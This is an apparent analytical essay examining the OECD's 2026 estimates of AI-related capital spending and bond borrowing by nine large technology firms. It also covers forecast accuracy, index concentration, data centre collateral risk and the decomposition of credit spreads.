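| Period | 2026–2030 | 2025–2028 | 2025–2030 |
| Whose spending | Nine listed firms | Anyone, worldwide | Anyone, worldwide |
| Data centres for AI | Yes, if one of the nine pays | Yes | Yes |
| Other data centres | Yes, if one of the nine pays | Yes | No |
| Warehouses and offices | Yes | No | No |
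| Power plants | Only if one of the nine pays | No | Yes |

The table's last column differs from the OECD's account. The OECD stressed that McKinsey's $5.2 trillion excludes investment by cloud providers, including hyperscalers, and treated that figure as additional to the hyperscalers' $4.1 trillion. McKinsey's article encourages this reading. It divides the $5.2 trillion among three groups: $0.8 trillion for builders, $1.3 trillion for energy and equipment suppliers, and $3.1 trillion for "technology developers and designers", meaning chip and server makers. It lists hyperscalers in a separate group whose spending it did not estimate.

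But the $3.1 trillion is for processors, memory, servers and racks, which chip makers sell and data centre owners buy. An allowance for replacing the chips every four years also makes sense only as a cost to the owner. McKinsey's *The data center dividend* presents the same research as a list of costs, including labour, land and electrical equipment. The $5.2 trillion also works out at about $42 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly what Van Nieuwerburgh estimated an owner would pay to build and equip an AI campus. McKinsey appears to have sorted the money by who receives it, and the hyperscalers are among the largest payers.

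If Microsoft buys $1 billion of chips in 2027 for a new AI data centre, the OECD's total includes the purchase as capex, Morgan Stanley's includes it as hardware, and McKinsey's almost certainly includes it under the chip makers. Adding the three totals would count that $1 billion three times. Subtracting one total from another does not work either, because each includes things the others omit. For example, only the OECD's total includes an Amazon warehouse, and only McKinsey's includes a power plant that a utility builds for a data centre.

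This weakens one of the OECD's arguments. The OECD used the $5.2 trillion to question whether the bond market could absorb so much borrowing by other industries on top of the hyperscalers' borrowing. Much of the $5.2 trillion is probably the hyperscalers' own spending, although utilities and property developers will certainly need money too.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

The OECD relied on analysts who had greatly underestimated these firms' capital spending in 2024 and 2025. At the start of each year, the consensus implied that hyperscaler capital spending would grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

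Alphabet, for example, said in February 2025 that it would spend $75 billion that year, when analysts had expected $58.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Fortune described its 2026 plan of nearly $185 billion as double its 2025 spending, so it must have spent over $90 billion in 2025. Companies sometimes misjudge their own spending too. In October 2024 Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, according to Platformonomics, but its forecast was off by almost $9 billion.

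Forecasts for 2026 rose in the same way. The first figure in the table is implied by Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an article for the investment firm Coatue. The next two are from Goldman Sachs, and the last two are Goldman figures that Finviz's *AI Overdrive* quoted. The forecasts may not all cover exactly the same companies.

| When analysts made the forecast | Expected capex in 2026 |
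|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $314 billion |
| Before third-quarter results, autumn 2025 | $465 billion |
| December 2025 | $527 billion |
| Before fourth-quarter results, early 2026 | $540 billion |
| After most fourth-quarter results | $667 billion |

The last jump, of $127 billion, came only weeks before the OECD published its report. The OECD's notes do not date its consensus estimates, so the estimates may or may not include that jump. Either way, the $4.1 trillion already looked cautious in March. In February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), a report by the credit research firm CreditSights, forecast that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $750 billion in 2026. At that rate, those five would spend $3.75 trillion from 2026 through 2030, leaving only $350 billion of the OECD's total for the other four firms and all growth after 2026.

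The $750 billion was also more than the $664 billion that Patkar and colleagues had forecast seven months earlier for every data centre in the world in 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the five firms also build warehouses and offices. But Morgan Stanley later raised its forecast for the firms themselves. In July 2025 its analysts expected hyperscalers to spend almost $1.6 trillion from 2025 to 2028. *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks*, which Morgan Stanley published in August 2026, forecast that the five largest American firms would spend about $3.4 trillion from 2026 to 2028 alone.

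Forecasts for years further ahead have had larger errors. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) examined more than a decade of forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. By August 2026, analysts had raised their estimates of fiscal 2027 capex by an average of 183% from their first published figures. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The average revision over the previous decade was 33%, so these forecasts tended to start too low even before the AI boom, though by much less.

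A study described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) found that companies invest more efficiently when analysts publish capex forecasts for them, especially if the analysts know the industry well. This is evidence that the forecasts contain useful information, but not that anyone can predict capex five years ahead.

Analysts also tend to assume that rapid growth will soon stop. In Vanguard's chart, which uses a later consensus, capex rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely changes until 2030. The total for 2026 to 2030 is about $5.4 trillion, $1.3 trillion more than the OECD's. But five large firms' capex grew by about 70% a year between 2023 and early 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. If capex grew at that rate from Vanguard's 2025 figure, cumulative capex from 2026 would nearly reach the OECD's $4.1 trillion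 by the end of 2028.

Such forecasts can also turn out too high. On the same trend, the firms' capex would soon exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they could continue the trend only if investors kept supplying more money. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended in a sharp fall that forecasters did not predict. Spending on telecom equipment grew 35% in 2000, and two investment firms expected another 20% in 2001, according to IT World Canada. Instead, capex by North American network operators fell 28% that year, from $92 billion to $66 billion, as estimated by the research firm RHK in Lightwave's *North American service-provider capital expenditures to rebound in 2003* (2002).

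RHK then expected $53 billion for 2002. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* reported that RHK soon lowered its forecast to between $46 billion and $51 billion. Revenue had peaked in 1998, two years before capex, and some operators had kept building because they were locked into two- or three-year contracts.

The OECD's figures for 2026 and 2027 were probably too low, because the firms had already announced much higher spending and projects under way take time to cancel. Judging by the record, there is little reason to trust the consensus for 2029 and 2030, which could be too high or too low. If spending fell as it did in 2001, the five-year total would be well below what the first two years suggest.

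## March 2026: how much the OECD expected the firms to raise from bonds

The OECD estimated the firms' future bond sales by multiplying their expected capex of $4.1 trillion by the share it assumed bonds would fund. It then compared the result with the average annual gross issuance of non-financial companies worldwide from 2020 to 2025.

### The three scenarios

The OECD's base case assumes that bonds fund 29% of capex, the nine firms' average ratio of bond sales to capex from 2020 to 2025. The firms would then sell about $1.2 trillion of bonds by 2030, or $238 billion a year for five years. That annual amount is nearly twice their record sales of 2025, and the OECD equated it to 9% of average past issuance.

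The OECD's high case assumes that bonds fund 50% of capex. Its charts also show a low case of 20%, which does not appear in the text. The OECD did not explain why it chose either figure, so both are best treated as illustrative.

| | Low case | Base case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capex funded by bonds | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| Bond sales, 2026–2030 | $0.82 trillion | $1.19 trillion | $2.05 trillion |
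| Average per year | $164 billion | $238 billion | $410 billion |
| Compared with average yearly issuance, 2020–2025 | about 6% | 9% | 15% |

The 6% is calculated from the other two cases, since the OECD's text gives no figure for the low case.

The OECD did not state the yearly issuance it used for comparison, but it can be calculated from the OECD's percentages. If $238 billion is 9% of the total, the total is about $2.6 trillion. The high case gives about $2.7 trillion, and rounding could explain the difference. Other OECD figures give a similar total for 2025. The nine firms' $122 billion was 45% of all bonds that technology companies sold that year, and technology companies sold 9.6% of all non-financial bonds. Together these imply total non-financial issuance of about $2.8 trillion, slightly above the six-year average.

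On the same figures, the nine firms sold about 4% of the world's non-financial bonds in 2025. The base case would roughly double that.

The 9% and 15% are the nine firms' future bond sales as percentages of a past total, so they are not forecasts of market share. If all other companies kept selling as many bonds as before, the nine firms' extra sales would enlarge the market, and their share of it would be about 8% in the base case and 14% in the high case.

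### Which figure is the OECD's forecast

The executive summary and the press release, the OECD's *With pressures rising in global debt markets* (2026), give the 15% but not the 9%. The OECD's overview page lists $1.2 trillion as the "expected" bond sales, a figure from the base case. A reader who combines these figures could easily conclude that $1.2 trillion of bonds would equal 15% of past issuance, when the OECD puts it at 9%.

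The OECD described the 15% as a yearly average for 2026 to 2030 in its key findings, but as the figure for 2030 alone in the body of the chapter.

The arithmetic supports reading the 15% as a yearly average. Half of $4.1 trillion, spread over five years, is $410 billion a year, which is 15% to 16% of $2.6 trillion. If the 15% applied only to 2030, the firms would sell about $400 billion of bonds that year and their capex would be about $800 billion, which is less than their five-year average of $820 billion. But in early 2026 analysts forecast only $540 billion to $667 billion for that year, so spending in later years has to be well above the average to reach $4.1 trillion. The scale on the OECD's capex chart runs up to $1,050 billion, which also suggests a high figure for 2030. If capex reached $900 billion that year, bond sales in the high case would be about 17% of $2.6 trillion.

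### Whether past bond sales paid for capex

The 29% compares all the bonds the firms sold with all their capex, whatever the bonds paid for. For example, it includes all $14 billion of the bonds Apple sold in February 2021. Apple's *Prospectus Supplement*, the legal document for the sale, listed share buybacks and dividends as the first uses of the money, followed by working capital, capex, acquisitions and debt repayment.

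The OECD's own research suggests that this is common. Its *Global Debt Report 2025* (2025) covers bond prospectuses from 2000 to 2021 that gave a specific use for the money. Weighted by the size of the sale, 72% mentioned refinancing and 9% mentioned payments to shareholders. The OECD also found that non-financial companies sold $12.9 trillion more in bonds between 2009 and 2023 than the pre-2008 trend implied but invested $8.4 trillion less, so bond sales have been a poor guide to investment across companies in general.

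The 29% could still give a reasonable forecast of the firms' total bond sales, provided they keep borrowing in the same proportion to capex. A firm that builds a data centre with its own cash and borrows to pay dividends ends up with the same debt as one that borrows to build and pays dividends from its cash. But the 29% is weaker evidence that all of the $1.2 trillion will "fund capital expenditure needs", as the OECD put it.

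But the ratio of bond sales to capex has not been stable. According to IESE Business School, bond sales by the big American technology firms rose from $20 billion to $109 billion in 2025. Their capex grew by only 50% to 70%, so the ratio more than tripled in a year.

The 29% may also be too high for the firms that do most of the building. Reuters' *US Corporate Bond Issues to Jump to $2.46 Trillion* (2026) forecast that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would sell $140 billion of bonds in 2026, about five times their 2020 to 2024 average, which works out to about $28 billion a year. Vanguard's figures put hyperscaler capex at about $157 billion a year over the same period, so bond sales were roughly 18% of capex. Apple and IBM probably pulled the OECD's average up, since both can sell a lot of bonds without building many data centres. The groups of firms don't match exactly, so this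 is only a rough check.

The same sources give a ratio of about 26% for 2025 alone, so the base case comes close to assuming that the firms will keep borrowing as they did in 2025.

### What happens when capex exceeds cash flow

The OECD called its base case "conservative", which was debatable given the forecasts available in late 2025. The bank UBS estimated in *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* that big technology companies were still paying for 80% to 90% of their planned capex from operating cash flow. That left 10% to 20% for outside finance of every kind, well below the 29% the OECD expected from bonds alone.

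Bank of America expected the firms to become even less dependent on lenders. *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’* (Ma, 2025) reported the bank's forecast that operating cash flow at five large American firms would rise from $577 billion in 2025 to $1.1 trillion in 2029. The bank's analysts put capex in 2029 at $632 billion, which would leave the firms almost $470 billion to spare that year.

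Six months later, however, *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reported that JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to spend more than $1.1 trillion on capex in 2027, against operating cash flow of just over $900 billion. That would leave the firms about $200 billion short before they paid dividends or repaid existing debt. Other analysts also saw spending rising faster than operating cash flow, according to Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026).

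A fixed ratio works badly here. While a firm's cash covers its capex, it can choose how much to borrow. Once capex exceeds its cash, it needs outside money for every extra dollar it spends. The table shows this for a hypothetical firm with operating cash flow of $100 billion.

| Capex | Cash shortfall | Bond sales at 29% of capex |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | none | $23 billion |
| $120 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion |
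| $160 billion | $60 billion | $46 billion |

On JPMorgan's figures for 2027, the hyperscalers would be close to the middle row. Bonds at 29% of capex would raise about $320 billion, enough to cover the $200 billion shortfall and leave some money for dividends and maturing debt. So 29% is not obviously too low for that year. But if the firms spent another $100 billion with no change in cash flow, they would need another $100 billion of outside funding, while the OECD's method would add only $29 billion of bonds.

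The firms could sell shares to raise some of the money. Aldasoro and colleagues doubted they would rely heavily on share sales, because AI share prices are volatile, companies can sell new shares on good terms only at certain times, and each sale dilutes the existing owners. The firms could also cut their spending. UBS expected higher borrowing costs to discourage managers from taking on too much debt. The OECD's method doesn't account for this, because it keeps the share raised from bonds at 29% whatever the interest rate.

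An average for nine firms also hides how much they differ. Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029, even though the five firms together had plenty of cash. Oracle can't draw on the other firms' cash, so it may have to borrow far more than 29% of its capex, although the bank thought it had little room for more debt.

### Bonds that other companies sell for the nine firms

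The OECD counted only bonds that the nine firms sold directly, and acknowledged that this probably understates their borrowing. Including Beignet Investor's $27.3 billion of bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus would raise the 2025 total by 22%.

Such deals also lower the forecast, because a leased campus doesn't count toward the firm's capex. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) called them "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

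Suppose a firm wants a $10 billion campus. If the firm builds it, the OECD's method adds $10 billion to capex and $2.9 billion to expected bond sales. If a special purpose vehicle (SPV) builds the campus and leases it to the firm, the method adds nothing to either figure. Yet the SPV may borrow $8.5 billion or more, since JPMorgan found that loans covered more than 85% of project costs on average, according to Estrada. As the firms use SPVs more, the OECD's estimate falls and lenders have to supply more, though some of that money will come from banks and private credit funds instead of bond investors.

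### How much of the $1.2 trillion would be new debt

The $1.2 trillion is gross issuance, so part of it would only replace old bonds, such as the $2.5 billion of Apple's 2021 bonds that fell due in February 2026.

The OECD did not estimate how much of the $1.2 trillion would be new debt, but it can be roughly calculated. Bank of America expected the five large American firms to owe $433 billion at the end of 2025, according to Ma. Investment-grade companies worldwide must repay 24% of their bonds within three years, according to the OECD. At that pace, the five firms would have to repay about $170 billion by the end of 2030. If they refinanced all of it, about $1 trillion of the $1.2 trillion would be new debt, or roughly $200 billion a year. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the other four firms also have bonds to replace.

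The $2.6 trillion used for comparison is also a gross figure. Net issuance by investment-grade non-financial companies was about $380 billion in 2025. Another $200 billion a year would be more than half of that, and in the high case the nine firms' new debt would nearly equal it. A single year is limited evidence, and the 2025 figure already includes the firms' own borrowing. Even so, the OECD's 9% is a poor guide to how much new money investors would have to provide.

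### The years used for comparison

The OECD noted that its average includes 2020 and 2021, both record years for company borrowing. Those years raise the average, which makes the nine firms' future bond sales look smaller. If the average without them were $2.4 trillion (an invented figure), the base case would rise from 9% to 10% and the high case from 15% to 17%.

But the average also includes 2022 and 2023, when higher interest rates pushed company borrowing down to some of its lowest levels in a decade, which offsets at least part of the effect. The implied total for 2025, about $2.8 trillion, is also above the average, so the OECD's base does not seem badly inflated.

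Inflation has a small effect in the other direction. The OECD converted past bond sales into 2025 dollars, whereas analysts normally forecast capex in the dollars of each future year. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, the base case would fall from 9% to about 8.4% in 2025 dollars.

The capex forecast affects the estimate more than either adjustment does. Vanguard's chart shows a later consensus of about $5.4 trillion. At the same 29% of capex, bond sales would be almost $1.6 trillion, or about 12% of average past issuance.

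### How other forecasts compare

JPMorgan reached a similar ratio before the OECD. In November 2025 its strategists estimated that the AI build-out would need about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years, according to Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). That was about 29% of the $5.1 trillion the bank then expected the build-out to cost. The match is partly a coincidence, since JPMorgan was forecasting AI investment worldwide and the OECD all capex by nine firms.

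By June 2026 JPMorgan had raised its estimates to more than $2.1 trillion for investment-grade debt and $5.5 trillion for the total cost, so the debt's share of the cost had risen to about 38%. JPMorgan also forecast $4.1 trillion of total debt for the build-out, which is easy to confuse with the OECD's $4.1 trillion of capital expenditure.

In 2025, Morgan Stanley had expected bonds to play a much smaller role. The OECD cited the bank's estimate that outside investors would have to provide $1.5 trillion of the $2.9 trillion cost of data centres, and that debt would supply 77% of this, or nearly $1.2 trillion. Morgan Stanley expected $800 billion of that debt to be private credit, which left only about $350 billion for bonds and all other debt from 2025 to 2028. The nine firms sold $122 billion of bonds in 2025 alone.

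JPMorgan forecast in June that hyperscalers would sell $250 billion of bonds in 2026, $150 billion of them in the United States and the rest abroad. That is more than the OECD's base-case average of $238 billion a year, even though the OECD's method would imply below-average sales in 2026 because capex was still rising.

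## March 2026: why the OECD thought this borrowing would change debt markets

The OECD thought heavy borrowing by the nine firms could make bond markets more like stock markets. A few companies would owe more of the debt, and lenders would depend more on uncertain profits from AI. The borrowing would also come when investors were asking for very little extra yield to lend to companies.

### How concentrated the bond market could become

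At the end of 2025 the nine firms accounted for 12% of the value of the world's listed companies, more than the entire Chinese stock market. Corporate debt was much less concentrated. The 100 largest borrowers owed about a third of it, and that share had barely changed in 25 years.

The two markets differ partly because a company's weight in the stock market grows when its share price rises, even if it sells no new shares, while its weight in the bond market grows only if it borrows faster than other companies. The nine firms became very valuable while borrowing little, and the OECD pointed out that their low debts leave them room to borrow much more.

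To measure concentration, the OECD used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The HHI is the sum of every company's squared market share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten companies each owe 10% of the debt in a market, the HHI is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one of them borrows until it owes 40% and the other nine owe equal shares of the rest, the HHI doubles to 0.20. American authorities consider a market concentrated above 0.1 and highly concentrated above 0.18.

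By this measure, technology companies' bond debt is more concentrated than that of any other industry except telecommunications. Technology matters more to bond investors than telecommunications does because its share of all outstanding bonds is ten times larger. Its share of non-financial bond sales also grew quickly, from 5.7% in 2024 to 9.6% in 2025.

The OECD calculated the HHI for each industry separately. The HHI for the whole non-financial bond market would stay very low. If each of the four biggest spenders owed $600 billion by 2030, each would account for about 3% of a $19 trillion market, and together they would add only about 0.004 to the HHI. Debts that large would require borrowing on the scale of the OECD's high case.

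But the HHI doesn't measure whether borrowers are likely to get into trouble together. Four unrelated companies that each owe 3% of the debt are a small risk to an investor who holds the whole market. If all four have bet on AI and the bet fails, 12% of the investor's portfolio is in trouble at once.

### What this means for index funds

Many investors hold bonds through index funds, which buy every bond on a published list in proportion to the amount outstanding. The more a company borrows, the more of its debt these funds have to buy. A company with $20 billion of bonds in a $1 trillion index has a weight of 2%. If it sells another $30 billion, its weight rises to almost 4.9%. A fund with $10 billion to invest must then raise its holding from $200 million to about $485 million, and unless savers give it new money, it has to sell other companies' bonds to do so.

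An index fund buys new bonds whether or not they are a good investment. Bloomberg's *AI-Driven Debt Binge Threatens to Disrupt Passive Credit Funds* (2026) reported in February that some investors thought such buying had distorted measures of risk. *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market* (2026), from the asset manager Aviva Investors, described a "reflexive loop" in which more borrowing raises a company's index weight and so creates more demand for its bonds. Aviva sells actively managed funds, so it has a reason to criticise index funds. The loop has limits, because index funds buy only part of each bond sale and the other buyers can insist on a higher yield.

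In January, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, assumed that the firms would pay for 20% of their AI capital spending with investment-grade bonds over four years. On that basis, he projected that Amazon would become one of the three largest borrowers in the index and that Google would climb from 67th to eighth, according to Quartz (2026). IESE Insight reported that the five largest hyperscalers together could make up more than 5% of the American investment-grade index.

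Higher estimates usually cover a wider group of borrowers. City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026) reports that JPMorgan put AI and data centre borrowers at 14.5% of its American index and expected them to pass 20% by 2030. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026) put technology as a whole at about 10% of another American index, and banks at 21%. Bond investors therefore already have more money in banks than they are likely to have in the hyperscalers for some time.

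The nine firms made up 24% of the American stock market at the end of 2025, so a 5% weight in bonds would still be small by comparison. Damien Hill, who manages a bond fund at BNY, told Trustnet that bond concentration was "nowhere near" that of the stock market, though he thought it could get there if the firms kept borrowing at the same rate.

The OECD was also concerned that people who own both share and bond index funds would hold the same companies twice. The size of the effect depends on how much they hold in each. Suppose a saver has $60 in a world share fund and $40 in a bond fund. If the nine firms make up 12% of the share fund, the saver has $7.20 in their shares. If the firms' weight in the bond fund rises from 1% to 5%, the saver's holding of their bonds rises from $0.40 to $2, and the total exposure from $7.60 to $9.20. Most of the exposure still comes from shares, but the change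 matters more to someone who bought the bonds specifically to offset losses on technology shares.

### How likely the firms are to default

The nine firms are mostly safe borrowers for now, and the OECD called the risk of default minor. Even after selling billions of dollars of bonds, most hyperscalers will have leverage of 0.4 to 0.7 times, compared with just under three times for the average American investment-grade company, according to M&G Investments figures in another Quartz article (2026). Leverage here normally means debt divided by annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle is the exception, and Quartz described its borrowing as a necessity.

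Aviva Investors made a similar point despite its criticism of index funds. It thought the big technology firms might never earn back their AI spending but would survive, whereas the companies behind earlier investment manias often depended on new debt or shares and went bankrupt. It also suggested that some of the firms were safer borrowers than many governments.

High ratings are helpful evidence, but they also depend on forecasts. *Big tech, big debt*, by Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues at the European Central Bank (2026), noted that American technology firms often have ratings of AA- or higher. It warned that rating agencies' assumptions about revenue growth and debt may turn out to be wrong because AI is such a new business.

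The price of insuring some of the firms' debt against default had already risen. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps (CDS), in which the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year.

The price of insurance against default can rise even if investors don't think default is more likely. A bank that has lent a lot to Meta may buy insurance only to stay within its limit for a single borrower. The OECD said it could not separate this kind of demand from real worry about the firms. It also said that few people trade these contracts, so a handful of purchases can move the price.

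The BIS found that prices rose most for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. It attributed the rise to the volume of borrowing and to uncertainty about what the projects would earn. This suggests that doubts about repayment played at least some part, since hedging by large lenders would not obviously raise prices most for the weaker firms.

### Why lenders may be taking shareholders' risks

The OECD thought a change in the kind of risk lenders faced was more pressing than concentration. Lenders normally accept a limited return because it is fairly safe. Suppose lenders put $8 billion into a data centre business and the owners put in $2 billion. If demand for AI is strong and the business is soon worth $20 billion, the lenders get back their $8 billion with interest and the owners keep about $12 billion. If demand collapses and the business is worth $3 billion, the owners lose everything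 and the lenders lose $5 billion. The lenders depend on AI's success much as the owners do, but they get none of the extra profit if AI succeeds.

Property lenders usually protect themselves with collateral, an asset they can seize and sell if the borrower doesn't pay. This worked reasonably well for older data centres. According to the Goldman Sachs report *Powering the AI Era* (2025), the land, power supply and building made up most of the cost of a cloud data centre, so banks could lend against it much as they would against an office block.

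In an AI data centre, the computing equipment costs three to four times as much as everything else, according to Goldman Sachs's *Powering the AI Era*. If the data centre costs $10 billion, the building and its power and cooling systems account for only $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The rest is hardware that better chips may soon make less valuable. Goldman Sachs arranges loans for data centres, so it had little reason to exaggerate this problem.

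Other estimates put the ratio lower. Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for a 200-megawatt campus imply that the computing equipment is worth a little over twice as much as the buildings and power connections. Morgan Stanley's worldwide forecast implies a ratio of about 1.2, although it includes conventional data centres. Equipment is the larger cost in all three estimates, but a lender's position is quite different at a ratio of 1.2 than at 4.

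The building may also be hard to reuse. Companies can train AI models far from their users, so developers have put many training centres in remote places with cheap land and power. Customers using a finished model often need quick responses, which favours sites nearer to cities. *Powering the AI Era* warned that remote training centres could become less attractive if the industry shifts sooner than developers expect towards running models.

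If neither the hardware nor the building is reliable security, lenders have to rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent. The OECD concluded that the effective collateral is now the cash flow of the companies that sign the leases. The tenant's reliability can also affect the building's official value. Suppose a data centre earns $100 million a year after costs. An investor who wants a 6.5% return would pay about $1.54 billion for it. If a safer tenant persuades the investor to accept 6%, the price of the same building rises to $1.67 billion.

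*Powering the AI Era* says that owners save 0.5 to 1 percentage points of interest when they refinance their construction loans with bonds. Insurers and pension funds buy many of these bonds because they consider a leased data centre less risky than an unfinished one. That is sensible as long as the tenant can pay the rent, so a lease signed by Microsoft is excellent security, much better than one signed by a young AI company that may not succeed.

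The BIS thought separate vehicles set up to own data centres could spread financial stress in new ways. Private credit funds might stop lending when a vehicle needed to refinance, or a fall in a data centre's value might trigger a guarantee from the hyperscaler. Banks would also be exposed, because they provide these vehicles with credit lines.

The collateral problem doesn't apply in the same way to bonds the nine firms sell in their own names, which make up all of the OECD's $1.2 trillion base case. Large technology companies' bonds are normally unsecured, so buyers rely on the company's total earnings rather than a claim on a particular building, and most of the nine firms have large businesses that would survive a collapse in AI. The OECD's argument is strongest for data centre developers, separate financing vehicles and borrowers whose main tenant is an AI start-up. Meta's Hyperion bonds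 fall in between, since they fund no computers but still depend mostly on the tenant.

### Why credit spreads were so low

Credit spreads were so low at the end of 2025 that about 1.6% of the companies the OECD followed borrowed more cheaply than the governments whose bonds served as their benchmark. In its May review, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, still found spreads low by historical standards, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026).

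Healthy company finances seem an obvious explanation for narrow spreads. The median company in the OECD's sample earned 6.9 times its interest bill in 2024, compared with a historical average of 5.9. The OECD broke down the spreads on 6,600 investment-grade dollar bonds to see how much this mattered.

It began by measuring each bond's spread over an imaginary US government bond that makes the same payments on the same dates. It then used a statistical model to divide the spread into four parts:

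spread = default risk + difficulty of trading + features of the bond + remainder

For default risk, the OECD estimated how far each company was from being unable to cover its debts. The method, which the economist Robert Merton developed in 1974, starts from the fact that shareholders own whatever is left after a company pays its lenders. The share price and its movements therefore contain information about the value of all the company's assets (V) and how much that value tends to vary in a year (σ). With debts of D and a risk-free interest rate of r, the distance to default over one year is:

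distance = [ln(V/D) + r − σ²/2] / σ

A company with assets of $100 billion, debts of $60 billion, a σ of 20% and an interest rate of 4% has a distance of about 2.7. Its assets would fail to cover its debts within a year only if they performed about 2.7 standard deviations worse than expected. A safer company has a larger distance.

The measure of trading difficulty was the gap between the prices at which dealers offered to buy and sell each bond. The bond's features included its age, interest rate and time left until repayment. The remainder is the part of the spread that the model does not explain. The OECD interpreted it as the reward investors want for taking credit risk in general. For example, if the model predicts a spread of 90 basis points and the actual spread is 80, the remainder is minus 10 basis points.

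The average spread fell by 97 basis points between 2013 and the end of 2025. The OECD attributed 34 of those points to easier trading, while the part of the spread that reflects default risk rose slightly. So at least 63 points must have come from the remainder of the spread and from changes in the bonds themselves, although the OECD did not say how much came from each. The remainder has been negative since 2023 and recently reached its lowest level on record.

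This is evidence against the idea that spreads fell because default became less likely, though companies may well be in good health. Investors appear to have accepted less compensation for other reasons, so a buyer has little protection if sentiment changes. In the earlier example of a ten-year bond, a rise in the spread from 80 to 130 basis points cost the holder nearly 4% of the bond's value, almost five years' worth of the 80-point spread.

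### What the breakdown cannot prove

The OECD warned against attributing the 34 points to easier trading. Trading conditions can affect credit spreads, but dealers also often quote wider gaps between buying and selling prices because credit spreads have risen. A factor missing from the model could also have affected both trading conditions and spreads, which would make easier trading look more important than it was. The figures cover only investment-grade dollar bonds, and riskier bonds may have behaved differently.

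In a model of this kind, the remainders normally average about zero over the whole sample. A negative remainder therefore means that investors wanted less compensation for the same measured risks than they usually had since 2013, not that they wanted none. Because the sample starts in 2013, it leaves out the 2008 financial crisis.

The remainder also includes anything the model doesn't measure. The OECD argued elsewhere in the chapter that government debt had become riskier, which would raise government yields and narrow the gap between them and company yields. The model doesn't measure this effect separately, so some of what looks like a greater appetite for company risk may be a weaker appetite for government bonds.

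The measure of default risk relies on share prices, so if investors are too optimistic about AI, the companies involved will look safer than they are.

Spreads may also be low because of supply and demand. Savers have put a lot of money into corporate bond funds since 2008. When interest rates rose in 2022, net borrowing by companies fell sharply, but the funds still had money to invest and competed for fewer bonds. The OECD found this effect strongest among riskier bonds. Heavy borrowing by the nine firms would increase the supply of bonds, which is one reason spreads might not stay so low.

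### Who owns the bonds, and why they might sell together

Trading became easier partly because the firms doing it changed. Banks used to buy bonds from clients and hold them until they found another buyer. After the 2008 crisis, stricter rules made this more expensive, and investment funds and electronic trading firms took over much of the business. By November 2025, about half of American corporate bond trading was electronic. The share of American investment-grade bonds that went a week without a trade fell from 30% in 2016 to 10% in 2025, according to research the OECD cited.

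The new arrangement may work less well in a crisis. A bank that wanted to keep a client had a reason to buy that client's bonds in a bad week, but a trading firm that aims to sell within hours has little reason to buy when prices are falling. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, savers withdrew money from bond funds, and the funds had to sell bonds. Dealers reduced their own holdings instead of buying, and the market recovered only after central banks intervened. The OECD considered it unclear whether the arrangement that makes trading easier in normal times also makes crises worse.

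Ordinary bond funds, hedge funds and insurers can all sell at the same time, for different reasons. A bond fund has to pay savers who withdraw their money. An insurer has to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so a downgrade gives it a reason to sell. *The investor base for government and corporate bond markets* (OECD, 2026), the next chapter of the debt report, cites a study which found that insurers tend to sell downgraded bonds more when regulation limits them more tightly.

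Hedge funds are vulnerable because they borrow heavily. A fund might buy $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans. If the bonds lose 3% of their value, only $7 million of its own money is left. If its lender still requires the fund to cover a tenth of its holdings itself, the fund can hold only $70 million of bonds and has to sell $27 million worth. Those sales lower prices again and may force other funds to sell. Something similar happened in April 2025, when hedge funds sold US government bonds at the same time after the US government announced large tariffs.

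The Federal Reserve was concerned about such borrowing before the OECD published its report. Nicolaci da Costa's *Fed Flags High Financial Sector Leverage* quoted the Fed's November 2025 finding that hedge funds had steadily increased their leverage and that leverage at life insurers was in the top quarter of its historical range.

Most of the evidence for the shift towards what the OECD's press release called "more price-sensitive and leveraged investors" concerns government bonds. The ownership of corporate bonds has changed much less. The OECD found that foreign investors, insurers and banks have together held about two thirds of corporate bonds in the United States, Japan and the euro area since 2007. Foreign investors were the largest group in 2025, with 31%, but the figures don't show how many are patient pension funds and how many are hedge funds.

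Trouble could still spread from government bonds, because investors use them to price company debt. But many buyers of the nine firms' bonds are likely to keep them for years. Duquerroy and colleagues found strong demand for American technology firms' euro bonds from pension funds and insurers, which want safe, long-term assets. The OECD expected pension funds to want fewer long-term bonds, though, as more countries replace schemes that promise a fixed pension with ones whose payout depends on investment returns.

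### Bonds and shares moving together

Bonds give investors less protection if their prices increasingly fall at the same time as share prices. The OECD found two signs that this was happening. Credit spreads had begun to rise more when share prices fell, and since 2022 corporate bond and share prices had moved together more closely than in the 2010s. This increase in co-movement was more than twice as large for broad market indices as for the bonds and shares of the same companies.

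The OECD suggested that the new bond traders behave more like share traders, or that bond and share indices contain more and more of the same companies. It stressed that the data could not establish either explanation and that the difference between the two increases might not be statistically reliable.

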